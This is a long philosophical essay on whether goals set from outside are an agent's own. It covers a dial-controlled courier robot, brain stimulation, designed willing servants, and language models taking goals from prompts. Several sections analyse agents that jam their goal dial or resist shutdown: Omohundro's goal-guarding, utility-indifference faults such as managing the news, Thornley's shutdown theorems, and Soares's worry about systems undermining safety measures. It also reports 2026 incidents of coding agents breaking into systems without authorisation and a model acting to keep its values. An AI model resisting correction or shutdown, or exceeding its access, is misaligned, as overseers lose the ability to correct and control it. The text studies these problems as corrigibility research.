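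In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom revises his first case so that the neuroscientists press a single button. This briefly makes Plum's reasoning more selfish, as a bad smell can make someone judge more harshly, but the rest of the reasoning is his own. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of egoism are just enough to guarantee that Plum murders Ms White, so they induce exactly 15. If he had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her. Plum is therefore still responding to his circumstances, and the desire isn't irresistible, but Pereboom still thinks he isn't responsible. Matheson considers the change unnecessary because he believes that one reading of the original case survives Demetriou's objection.

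The two versions correspond to two ways of controlling the courier. If an operator at the depot set every state of its planner by remote control, the robot would have no goal, because nothing it registered about the roadworks would lead it to look for a detour. If an owner turns the dial once, the robot can still act on what it learns. When it learns that the road is closed, it finds another because it wants to reach the plant. So Demetriou's objection shows that some kinds of external control destroy an agent's goals, but using a dial to give the agent a goal and then leaving it to pursue that goal does not.

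### The survival machine

Dennett has little patience with thought experiments in which neuroscientists control professors. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, he recommends looking instead at how friends, acquaintances and laws help and hinder us. But his own best-known argument about goals that come from someone else, in the essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), is also science fiction.

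Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend four hundred years frozen in a capsule that needs protection and a supply of energy. You could build the capsule into a fixed installation, but it couldn't move if the river it relied on dried up or someone planned a road through the site. So you put it inside a large robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, and it may have to bargain or compete with other people's robots, so you design it to make its own plans. Some of these may take a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you for a different cause.

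Dennett argues that if the robot's goals aren't real because they derive from your wish to survive, then human goals aren't real either. On Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, our bodies are survival machines that natural selection built because they preserved genes, so our goals also derive from an earlier process of design. That includes your wish to see the twenty-fifth century, which a sceptic about the robot's goals would count as real.

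This is a convincing answer to the claim that a derived goal can't be a real one. It does less to show that the goal is the robot's own in the stronger sense, since Dennett's subject was how inner states come to be about anything. Evolution also differs from an owner in at least two ways. First, natural selection has no wishes, so a person who looks after her children isn't carrying out someone else's, though Pereboom's spontaneous machine suggests that this difference matters less than it seems to. Second, natural selection can't later replace her love of her children with an unrelated desire, while the owner can do something like that to the courier. The analogy with evolution therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the robot's factory goal is its own than to the same claim about the goal it acquired when its dial turned.

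Learning where our values came from can unsettle us. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that she got this belief from a pill. The belief might be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any justification for it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection undermines our values in a similar way, because it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was good. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Even if they succeed, they challenge our reasons for thinking our values are correct, but they don't show that we lack those values. If a pill gave somebody a taste for baobab fruit, finding out about the pill would give her no reason to doubt that she liked the fruit.

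### The man who took to Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a Dutch man whose tastes seemed to depend on an implanted device. He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within six months, and with the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

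Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he liked best. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years without tiring of it. He walked up and down the room as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film. But when the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

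Mr B.'s old taste returned when the stimulation stopped, which is the best evidence that the stimulation was responsible for the new one. If he had simply discovered Johnny Cash late in life, he wouldn't have stopped liking him when a battery ran out. It is less clear how the stimulation changed his taste. Mantione and colleagues consider whether the music had become a new obsession, but doubt it, because Mr B. enjoyed the songs and felt no discomfort if he couldn't play them. They also suggest that stimulation may have made him more confident, and that Cash's songs suited his new self-image. This would fit the interruptions just as well if his confidence faded when the current stopped. The interruptions were accidents, and nobody reports testing him when he didn't know whether the stimulator was on.

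*Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman with the same disorder who gave up smoking and lost weight after stimulation of the same region, but here too it was unclear whether the stimulation had directly caused either change. Mr B.'s case makes it plausible that a human preference can come and go with a device, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a doctor could choose the result. His stimulator had no setting that selected Johnny Cash, and he might have come to love another singer if the radio had been playing something else.

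It would be strange to deny that Mr B. really liked the songs, but it is harder to say whether the liking was his own. He endorsed it wholeheartedly, which would probably satisfy Frankfurt. He had agreed to the operation, though not to becoming a country music fan, and nobody chose the taste for him. Yet when the current stopped, he seems to have gone back to the Rolling Stones just as willingly, so his endorsement doesn't tell us which taste was really his, and perhaps both were, at different times.

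### Agents built to want to serve

If a machine can have interests that matter morally, its designer might avoid the problem of forced labour by making it want to work. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to some such designs in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). One of their examples is a conscious space probe that delights in its mission to plunge into the Sun. Dale and Saad cite them for the idea that such systems may be owed some autonomy in determining their own values. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

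It is hard to say why the desire would not be the probe's own. The probe endorses it, so it passes Frankfurt's test. Nobody erased any earlier values, so Mele's condition doesn't apply. The designers can add that without the desire there would have been a different probe, or none. Parents also shape their children's values before the children can object.

But most parents don't choose a child's values to make the child useful to them, and they can't ensure that those values last. A child brought up to take over the family bakery may think it over and become a dentist instead. So one reasonable complaint about the probe is that its makers have settled in advance what it will conclude whenever it reflects on its life. Leaving it free to explore other values, as Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend, would answer this complaint only if it cared about more than one thing. As Häggström argued about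 the paperclip maximiser, an agent judges a new goal by the standards it already has. A probe that cared only about reaching the Sun would always decide to go, however long it reflected. To give it a real choice, its designers would have to make it care about something else, such as its own survival, which it would then have to sacrifice to complete the mission.

### Counsel and manipulation

An agent that can reconsider its goals can also be talked out of them, and whether this counts as manipulation doesn't depend on whether the goal is instrumental or final. If a dispatcher tells the courier that the bridge is closed, the courier changes its route. The dispatcher has changed an instrumental goal by supplying a fact, and nobody would call that manipulation. But a swindler who lies about an investment manipulates you, and he too needs to change only your plans. A friend who takes you to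 your first opera may give you a new final goal, because you may come to love opera for its own sake, yet the friend hasn't manipulated you.

Truthfulness doesn't separate the two either. A campaigner could change what you care about by telling you only true stories, if he chose them carefully enough. Asking whether the adviser aims at a particular result doesn't help, because a good teacher does this too. She wants her pupils to understand fractions, and tries one explanation after another until they do.

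Another test is whether the person approves of the change. Approval beforehand is better evidence than approval afterwards, which proves little because the brainwashed Beth is delighted with her new life. Many people who are sure they would enjoy heroin, and would want more of it, refuse to try it because they don't trust the person they would become. By the same reasoning, the dean manipulated Beth because he produced a change she would have refused, by a method that gave her no chance to refuse. A colleague might have produced the same change by telling her honestly what she was missing by leaving the office at five, but she could have argued back.

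This test isn't precise. People welcome some changes they would have refused in advance, as reluctant parents sometimes do, and a patient manipulator could lead someone through a hundred small steps, each of which she accepted. The test also assumes there is already someone whose judgement counts. Beth had a view about how she wanted to live before the dean interfered, but the ordinary courier has no view about what it should want. Its owner can't consult it before turning the dial, so the test can't be used to decide whether he has manipulated it.

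## Does a switchable agent have many goals in turn, or one goal about the switch?

Someone troubled that a dial can change what the courier robot wants might argue that the robot has only ever wanted one thing, to deliver the parcels if the dial reads "deliver" and recycle them if it reads "recycle". On this description, turning the dial changes the robot's circumstances, as a closed road does, but not its goal.

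Any agent that wants one thing under one setting and something else under another can be redescribed in the same way, as having a single goal about the switch. If this redescription is legitimate, no switchable agent ever changes its goal, so a sceptic's objection to changeable goals doesn't apply to any of them.

### Cups and paperclips

The online discussion *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* imagines a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to produce cups. The agent knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to producing paperclips, and the only action open to it is to start a paperclip factory. The original poster thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory at once, since it already knows what it will want. One commenter replies that we can say the agent has a single goal, which is to make cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. The commenter compares this to an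 order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterwards. A potter who makes green cups in December and blue ones in January is following the same order in both months.

The commenter adds that how we conceptualise the agent has no effect on what it does. That is true, but the two descriptions fit different agents. An agent with the timed goal would build the factory in December so that it is ready for January. An agent that simply wants there to be cups, now and later, would have no use for the factory. It might spend December signing long contracts with potteries, because it expects to stop caring about cups and wants somebody to keep making them. By mid-January both agents could be making paperclips, and anyone who saw them only then couldn't tell them apart.

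Redescription is also too easy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a recipe that produces a fixed goal for any behaviour at all. A policy π is a rule that picks an action, given everything that has happened so far. Take any policy and define a utility function like this:

$$u^{\pi}(\text{history up to } t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the action at } t \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ picks}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

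An agent that follows π gets the maximum score at every step. By this construction, even if children turn a courier's dial every half minute, the courier has the constant goal of doing exactly what it does. Charlie Steiner makes the same point in the discussion of *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), a post by the blogger nostalgebraist. He grants that changing goals are always "equivalent to some fixed goal," but asks "so what?" He compares this to the universe, which still moves even though it is equivalent to its field equations.

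We can learn more about whether the robot has one goal or many from how it treats the dial before anyone turns it, because the candidate goals lead to different actions then. The fact that some fixed goal fits the robot's behaviour is no evidence either way.

### Three couriers

Suppose delivering the morning's parcels is worth 10 points and recycling them is worth 4. The dial is set to "deliver", with a 50% chance that the owner will turn it to "recycle" before the robot sets off. The robot can jam the dial in place, but loses 1 point by doing so. Engineers could build the robot to score its options in at least three ways.

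The first courier judges the future by its present goal. It wants deliveries, so it gives recycled parcels no value now, even if it may value them later. Leaving the dial alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while jamming it guarantees 10 − 1 = 9.

The second courier scores the morning by the dial's final reading. Leaving the dial alone gives it an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and jamming it again gives 9.

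The third courier scores the morning as the second does, but adds 6 to its score if the owner turns the dial. (The 6 is only a number in its calculations, not a payment.) Leaving the dial alone gives an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10, and jamming the dial gives 9.

| Courier | Value of leaving the dial alone | Value of jamming it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by its present goal | 5 | 9 | Jams the dial |
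| Judges by the final reading | 7 | 9 | Jams the dial |
| Judges by the final reading, with compensation | 10 | 9 | Leaves the dial alone |

If no one could touch the dial, the three robots would make the same deliveries by the same roads. The first has different goals in turn, while the other two each have one unchanging goal that refers to the dial. One of those two jams the dial and the other doesn't, so an agent can have a goal about its switch and still try to stop people from using it.

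The first two couriers look alike in the table, but they act differently if recycling becomes more valuable. If it is worth 20, the first courier still expects only 5 from leaving the dial alone, so it still jams the dial. The second now expects 15 from leaving the dial alone, but would do better by turning it to "recycle". If turning the dial also reduces its payoff by 1, it gets 19.

### Guarding a goal

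The first courier illustrates a well-known prediction about artificial agents. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then not only stop collecting books but also work against everything it had wanted. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect its goals from such changes.

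Bostrom makes the same argument for final goals, and suggests that for software, keeping those goals may matter more than continuing to exist. A program that could copy itself freely would lose little if one copy disappeared, as long as the others kept pursuing the same goals.

On this account the agent guards its goal only as a means to achieving it. The first courier's goal contains no clause about the dial, but it jams the dial because otherwise the parcels may end up as pulp. This is a counterexample to the claim, made by one commenter on the cups puzzle, that an agent will resist a change only if its goal is "X, and never let this change" rather than simply X. The commenter would be right about an agent that cared only about the present moment, since a later change of goal couldn't affect anything it wanted.

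Everitt and colleagues work out when the argument holds. They compare agents that can rewrite their own utility functions, and show that the outcome depends on how an agent evaluates an action at time t. Two of their formulas are:

$$Q^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(\text{history to }k)\Big]\qquad Q^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(\text{history to }k)\Big]$$

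Each adds up the scores the agent expects from now on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The subscript on u shows which goal the agent scores by. The "realistic" agent on the left uses u at time t, the goal it has when it decides, while the "hedonistic" agent on the right scores each later moment by the goal it will have by then. In forming its expectations, the realistic agent also takes into account that a changed goal would change its behaviour, which the hedonistic one, as written here, doesn't.

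Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, it will only modify itself in ways that serve its original goal equally well, at least in the situations it actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a similar proof, but assumes that an agent would modify itself only for a definite gain, since otherwise there would be no point. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, but still assume that the agent knows what each modification would do.

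They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which scores the future by its present goal but doesn't realise that a modification would alter what it does. It sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may wreck its own circuits by accident. An ignorant courier would expect 10 if it left the dial alone, because it would expect to deliver regardless of the dial's setting, and 9 if it jammed the dial. These are the same figures as for the compensated courier. So a robot that lets its owner turn the dial may be indifferent to the change, or it may not realise that the change will alter what it does.

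The proofs concern agents that change themselves, whereas the courier's owner turns its dial. Everitt and colleagues do say that a realistic agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goal. The proofs also assume that utility functions don't depend on modifications. If turning the dial counts as a modification, the theorem doesn't cover a goal such as "deliver if the dial reads 'deliver'".

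Even agents that judge by their present goals sometimes have reason to change them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets its enemies see it. A courier, for instance, might give itself the goal of chasing parcel thieves across the city, whatever it loses by doing so, because thieves who knew about the goal would leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. In both examples, the change serves the agent's present goal. Goals that refer to themselves can also give an agent reason to change them, though these cases are odder.

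An agent that is still acquiring its values has more opportunity to interfere. As Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*, if an agent updates its values while doing its job, its current values affect how it does the job, and therefore what it learns next. For example, a courier that is supposed to learn from its owner's complaints might arrange to be out whenever he visits.

### The easiest goal to satisfy

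The second courier scores outcomes much as the hedonistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and wants as much reward as possible. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest score. For a hedonistic agent, this change gives the highest total possible in any history, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent no longer needs to win at chess and only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function.

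Similarly, the second courier jams the dial only because "deliver" is its best setting. If the dial had a "wait" setting that gave 12 for standing still, the robot would give up 1 to turn the dial there and would stand in the depot all day. The robot wants a high score by the standard in force, and delivering is one way to get it, so it would be misleading to say that it wants parcels delivered for their own sake.

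This is different from wanting to obey the dial. A robot that cared only about obedience would value recycling on "recycle" as much as delivering on "deliver". With both worth 10, it would expect 10 from leaving the dial alone and 9 from jamming it, so it wouldn't interfere. The third courier gets the same result by adding 6 to the lower number.

### Compensation and its faults

Armstrong proposed making agents indifferent to a change of goal by adding a correction equal to whatever they would lose by it. For the courier this is 10 − 4 = 6. The correction doesn't have to be exact if the robot also loses something by interfering with the dial. If it loses 1 by interfering in either direction, it leaves the dial alone as long as the correction is between 4 and 8. With a smaller correction it jams the dial, and with a larger one it turns the dial to "recycle" itself. If it loses only 0.1, the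 safe range shrinks to between 5.8 and 6.2, and if it loses nothing, only 6 will do. A robot with a slightly wrong correction might therefore behave well until the dial becomes easier to interfere with.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) studied this idea for agents with a shutdown button and found serious faults in it. One is that an indifferent agent has no reason to look after the button, so it won't repair a broken one or put one in a new machine it builds.

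A similar problem arises if the robot can prepare for being switched. Say it can buy a trolley for 0.5 that raises the value of recycling from 4 to 8. If the engineers recalculate the correction, it falls from 6 to 2, and the robot still gets 10 whether or not anyone turns the dial, so it won't buy the trolley however likely the switch is. If the engineers keep the correction at 6, the robot will buy the trolley. But it then gets 14 if the dial is turned and only 10 if it isn't, so it would give up 1 to turn the dial itself.

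Another fault is what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose delivering is worth 10 on clear days and 2 on days when the roads flood, and half of all days are flooded, so delivering is worth 6 on average. The correction raises the value of a turned dial to what the robot expects when the dial stays put, which is also 6. Now suppose the robot can arrange for its owner to turn the dial only on flooded days. The dial then stays put only on clear days, when delivering is worth 10, so the correction raises the value of flooded days to 10 as well. The robot's expected score rises from 6 to 10, though no more parcels arrive. So a robot that is indifferent to whether its owner turns the dial may still have a strong preference about when he does.

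Koen Holtman developed the approach for a control more like the courier's dial. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), he describes an agent with a dedicated input through which people can replace its utility function while it runs. A safety layer removes some or all of the agent's incentive to manipulate that input. He proves this for idealised agents and says the layer creates a kind of "bureaucratic blindness" in them.

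Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, approaches the difficulty more generally. His agents have a shutdown button, which is like a dial whose only other setting is "off". At some point the agent can leave the button alone, and then the chance that somebody presses it is g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the chance to f, or try to cause it, which raises the chance to h. Let U be the value the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P the value it expects if someone presses it. For an agent that maximises expected value, leaving the button alone is worth gP + (1 − g)U and preventing the press is worth fP + (1 − f)U. Subtracting one from the other, and doing the same for causing the press, gives:

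$$\text{Prevent}-\text{Leave}=(g-f)(U-P)\qquad\qquad \text{Cause}-\text{Leave}=(h-g)(P-U)$$

If U is greater than P, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if P is greater than U, it gains by causing it. If they are equal, it gains nothing either way. For the couriers, g is 0.5 and f is 0, while U − P is 10, 6 and 0. So jamming the dial gains them 5, 3 and 0 before subtracting the 1 they lose by jamming it, which agrees with the table.

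Thornley's First Theorem reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected value. It does assume, among other things, that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and that the agent predicts its own later choices when deciding what to do now. His Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. Under his Third Theorem, the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. A courier that plans next year's deliveries would give up more to protect its dial than one that thinks only about this morning's.

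One way out may be an agent that lacks a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who can't choose between a year in Lisbon and a year in Oslo may still be unable to choose after you add ten pounds to the Oslo offer. If she had been indifferent, the ten pounds would have made her choose Oslo. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. The compensated courier has no such gap, so an unexpected short cut to Mill Lane would be enough to make it want the dial left at "deliver". Thornley has since proposed training agents to have preferential gaps between being shut down sooner and later.

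### Is resistance a sign of a genuine goal?

Suppose an agent wants parcels delivered next year, knows that turning the dial would stop it delivering them, and could easily prevent this but doesn't. One might conclude that it never much wanted them delivered. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* makes the point with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would turn him into a homicidal maniac. If he shrugged and swallowed it, we would doubt his commitment to non-violence.

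But Gandhi knows what the pill does, his commitment concerns the future, and he has no stronger reason to take it. If any of these were not true, he might take the pill even though his commitment was real. A courier that wants to deliver won't guard its goal if it doesn't know the goal is in danger. A thirsty man wants water but doesn't want to stay thirsty. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake, though she may not like children much when she decides.

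The compensated courier is harder to explain in this way. It knows about the dial and can plan for next year, but it does nothing to protect its goal. However, it is indifferent only to where the dial points. While the dial points to "deliver", it scores 10 for delivering the parcels and nothing for leaving them in a ditch, so it will still look for a detour. Similarly, a supply teacher may work hard to get her class through an exam and not mind if the head moves her to another class tomorrow. She is less devoted than a colleague who would fight the move, but she really does want her pupils to pass.

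Resistance to being switched also doesn't show what an agent wants. The second courier jams its dial as firmly as the first, but it would abandon deliveries for a setting with a bigger number.

### Do capable agents need fixed goals?

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why people expect advanced AI systems to have unchangeable goals. They usually imagine an agent with what he calls a wrapper, a fixed final goal that stands outside all of the agent's abilities and determines when the agent uses them. Nothing the agent learns can change this goal. But humans, the most capable agents we know, have goals that often change, and they often welcome the change. He accepts that an agent with a wrapper would guard its goal, but he objects that this doesn't explain why an agent would have a wrapper.

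In his later post, nostalgebraist describes someone who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. Such changes are ordinary, and nobody thinks his childhood love of spaceships was fake because he did nothing to make it last. If a goal were genuine only when the person who had it resisted replacing it, hardly any child would have a genuine goal.

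Defenders of fixed goals reply that changeable goals tend to become stable as agents become more capable. In one reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Alice turns into a werewolf whenever the moon is full. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, so human Alice will chain up the werewolf or look for a cure once she can. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, because both lose if one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off.

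Alice is a switchable agent whose external control is the moon, and her story gives a good reason why some switchable agents would try to stop being switchable. That reason depends on each Alice caring about what happens during the other's turn. A werewolf that wanted only to run through the woods tonight would have no reason to bargain, and neither would the compensated courier, whose score doesn't drop when the dial moves.

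Vladimir Nesov, replying to nostalgebraist's second post, expected strong pressure towards fixed goals. He argued that consistent decision-making seems to imply them, and that agents without them may build successors that have them. Another commenter, TurnTrout, asked why consistency should imply fixed goals, and said that as far as he could tell nobody had ever observed an AI system with one goal active in every situation. Researchers have since reported a language model acting to keep its values, but a system can protect some of its values in some circumstances without having a single fixed goal.

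But the human examples don't show that changeable agents are generally open to persuasion. In the same discussion, Donald Hobson imagines a paperclip maximiser that starts maximising staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Someone might change its goal by showing it such a walrus, but nobody could argue it out of making paperclips. Turning the courier's dial is much more like showing the maximiser the walrus than like giving it a good argument.

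When people welcome a change in what they care about, they usually have some say in it. A reply to nostalgebraist's first post describes someone with everyday values, such as honesty and kindness, who has to decide which charity to support. Her values don't give a clear answer, so she considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. It helps with the charities, but it also seems to recommend some things she finds appalling, so she adopts a restricted version or gives it up. She accepts only as much of the new value as fits with her old ones, which may be why she doesn't feel the need to defend them. The courier's present goal has no such influence over what the owner chooses when he turns the dial.

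A defender of fixed goals could still argue that people have them at a deeper level. Bostrom suggests that we may let our goals drift because we don't know exactly what they are, so some apparent changes may be discoveries. That is plausible for a man who thinks he wants to be a lawyer and finds out that he only wanted his father's approval. It is less plausible for the child who loved spaceships. We could say that his goal was always to study whatever he would one day find fascinating, just as we could say that the cup-maker always wanted cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. But a child with that goal would presumably take some interest in what he might love at thirty, and most eight-year-olds don't.

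## Do language models that take their goals from a prompt want anything?

Large language models, which many people use every day, are something like the imaginary courier robot. A large language model is a neural network that its developers train first to predict how a text will continue, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. What it does depends on the prompt, which is the text someone gives it to work from. Someone can prompt it to write a sonnet and then to play chess to win, without altering the network in between.

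The prompt is therefore a real external control, since it comes from outside the model's own deliberation and largely decides what the model pursues. But a model has to read its prompt, which reaches it by the same route as everything else it learns about its situation, whereas the courier doesn't have to understand its dial. The edits that redirected the maze-solving network didn't require it to read anything either. A model can also decline to do what the prompt asks, as chatbots do when someone wants help with a weapon. In this respect a prompt is more like an order than an electrode, and its power depends on habits of cooperation that the model acquired in training.

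The model also writes part of its own prompt, so the user is not the only influence on what it does. As Goldstein explains in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a chatbot adds each word it produces to the text so far, then uses the whole text to choose the next word. After an hour's work on a computer program, most of the text steering the model may be its own. The user can still type "stop that and write a poem", and the model will usually do so.

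### Soares and Christiano

In 2023 Nate Soares argued that AI systems were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, for much the same reason that they didn't seem to want anything. He meant wanting in the behaviourist sense, which he illustrated with a blender. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

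Soares thinks long tasks call for this kind of persistence because nobody can plan them completely in advance. A biologist who tried to plan her whole research programme would need a different plan for each possible result of the first experiment, and more for each result of the second. She would find it easier to work out each step as she goes. But if she changed her goal after every setback, she would rarely reach the one she started with.

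Soares added that the target needn't be the one the engineers had in mind. An observer might have thought early humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Birth control showed that humans wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, which had tended to go with having descendants. He expected something similar to happen with capable AI systems. By then, engineers would have built a machine that excelled at getting around obstacles, and anyone who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle.

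Paul Christiano objected that if a system wants something only in the sense that it finds good strategies when someone prompts it to, then "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt." Arguments about the risks of AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants. Christiano thought that Soares's argument got most of its force from using "want" in two senses. The reasoning he was criticising goes like this:

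1. A system that succeeds at a long task wants the outcome.
2. A system that wants an outcome will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in its way.
3. So a system that succeeds at long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures.

The first step is true almost by definition if wanting an outcome means getting around obstacles to reach it. The second is plausible if people can't remove the want by changing the prompt. Christiano proposed distinguishing these two kinds of wanting by asking the system which action would lead to the most of X, then which would lead to the most of Y. If it is still pursuing X while it answers the question about Y, it wants X in the sense that should worry people. If it simply answers each question well, it may just be good at predicting what actions lead to.

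One defender of Soares replied that Christiano had answered a different claim. Soares had said that a system must want something in order to plan for Y, not that it must want Y itself. If a friend asks a person how someone could destroy the world, he might work out a plan because he wants to answer his friend, without wanting to destroy the world. Likewise, a model that plans for whatever the prompt mentions might have the constant goal of answering well, or some other goal that answering serves. This resembles the worry that the courier's only real goal is to obey its dial, but the model's hidden goal might be less convenient than obedience.

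Another participant suggested that the two sides were describing different systems. A developer can place a language model inside a program that repeatedly asks it for the next step towards some goal and then carries out that step. The model alone may not want anything, because it would serve any other goal just as readily, but the model, its prompt and the program together form a system that keeps returning to one goal. Similarly, the courier robot's planner has no preference on its own between Mill Lane and the recycling plant, but the robot with its dial set to "deliver" does.

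This explains how Soares and Christiano could both be largely right. The combined system wants what the prompt specifies, and a different prompt would create a system that wants something else. But this leaves a difficulty for Christiano, because a new prompt can change what the system wants only if someone can get it in. If the combined system judged the future by its present goal, it would have a reason to keep the new prompt out, like the courier that jams its dial. So we shouldn't conclude that a system is safe because its goal came from a prompt without first finding out whether it tries to keep that goal.

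### Longer tasks since 2023

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimates about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its current tasks can reliably measure.

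As Soares expected, systems that do long tasks well show more of the behaviour he calls wanting. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software, break a large job into smaller ones, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They think it natural for an interpretationist to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification. In several incidents during 2026, agents also pursued a task by breaking into computer systems without authorisation.

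It is less clear that agents capable of long tasks have goals that outlast those tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents take their objectives from the user and start each session from a blank slate. An agent that has spent all day repairing one company's software will work just as hard for a rival the next morning. In the 2023 discussion, one participant predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks without having goals that operate across all situations. So far, coding agents fit that prediction quite well, though the language model that acted to keep its values during training is some evidence against it.

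Soares could reply that he was talking about systems that go on to work on much harder problems than those in their training. A better memory might also change the answer. If an agent kept its notes from one job to the next, it could carry over unfinished tasks, and the goals in a new prompt could then conflict with those from the old one.

### How hard do models try?

A system that wants what the prompt asks for should use the abilities it has to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this directly. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

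$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$ is the model's average score on a task, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average score from acting at random, and the remaining term is the best average score the model could get with its abilities. The formula gives 0 for a model that acts at random and 1 for a model that does as well as its abilities allow, so a weak model can get a 1 even on a task it does badly.

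In one task, models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, without knowing the blocks' heights. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements would cut the typical error to 0.2 cm. Suppose random choices would produce towers of 15 cm on average, and a model measuring as well as it can would average 17 cm. If it averages 16 cm instead, it scores 0.5.

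Everitt and colleagues also tested how well each model could measure by asking it to estimate a single block's height. Most models did this reasonably well when it was their only task but much worse when it was part of building a tower. Often they took too few measurements. In other tasks the researchers made one action in five go wrong at random, and sometimes interrupted the model with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

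These results show that a model's success at a task and its use of its abilities can vary separately, as competence and motivation do in the courier. But it isn't certain that the models lacked motivation. Remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower may be a separate ability, and a test of measuring alone wouldn't detect its absence. A tired cook who burns the onions while making the sauce may still care about the onions. Current models are also far better at long tasks than these were, so the scores are more useful for learning how to measure effort than for judging how much effort today's models make.

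### Prizes and exhortations

The goal in those tasks came from the prompt, but a model might also have preferences that don't come from any prompt. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes. Each model's choices were consistent enough to form a ranking of the outcomes. The developers presumably never intended some of these preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those from others.

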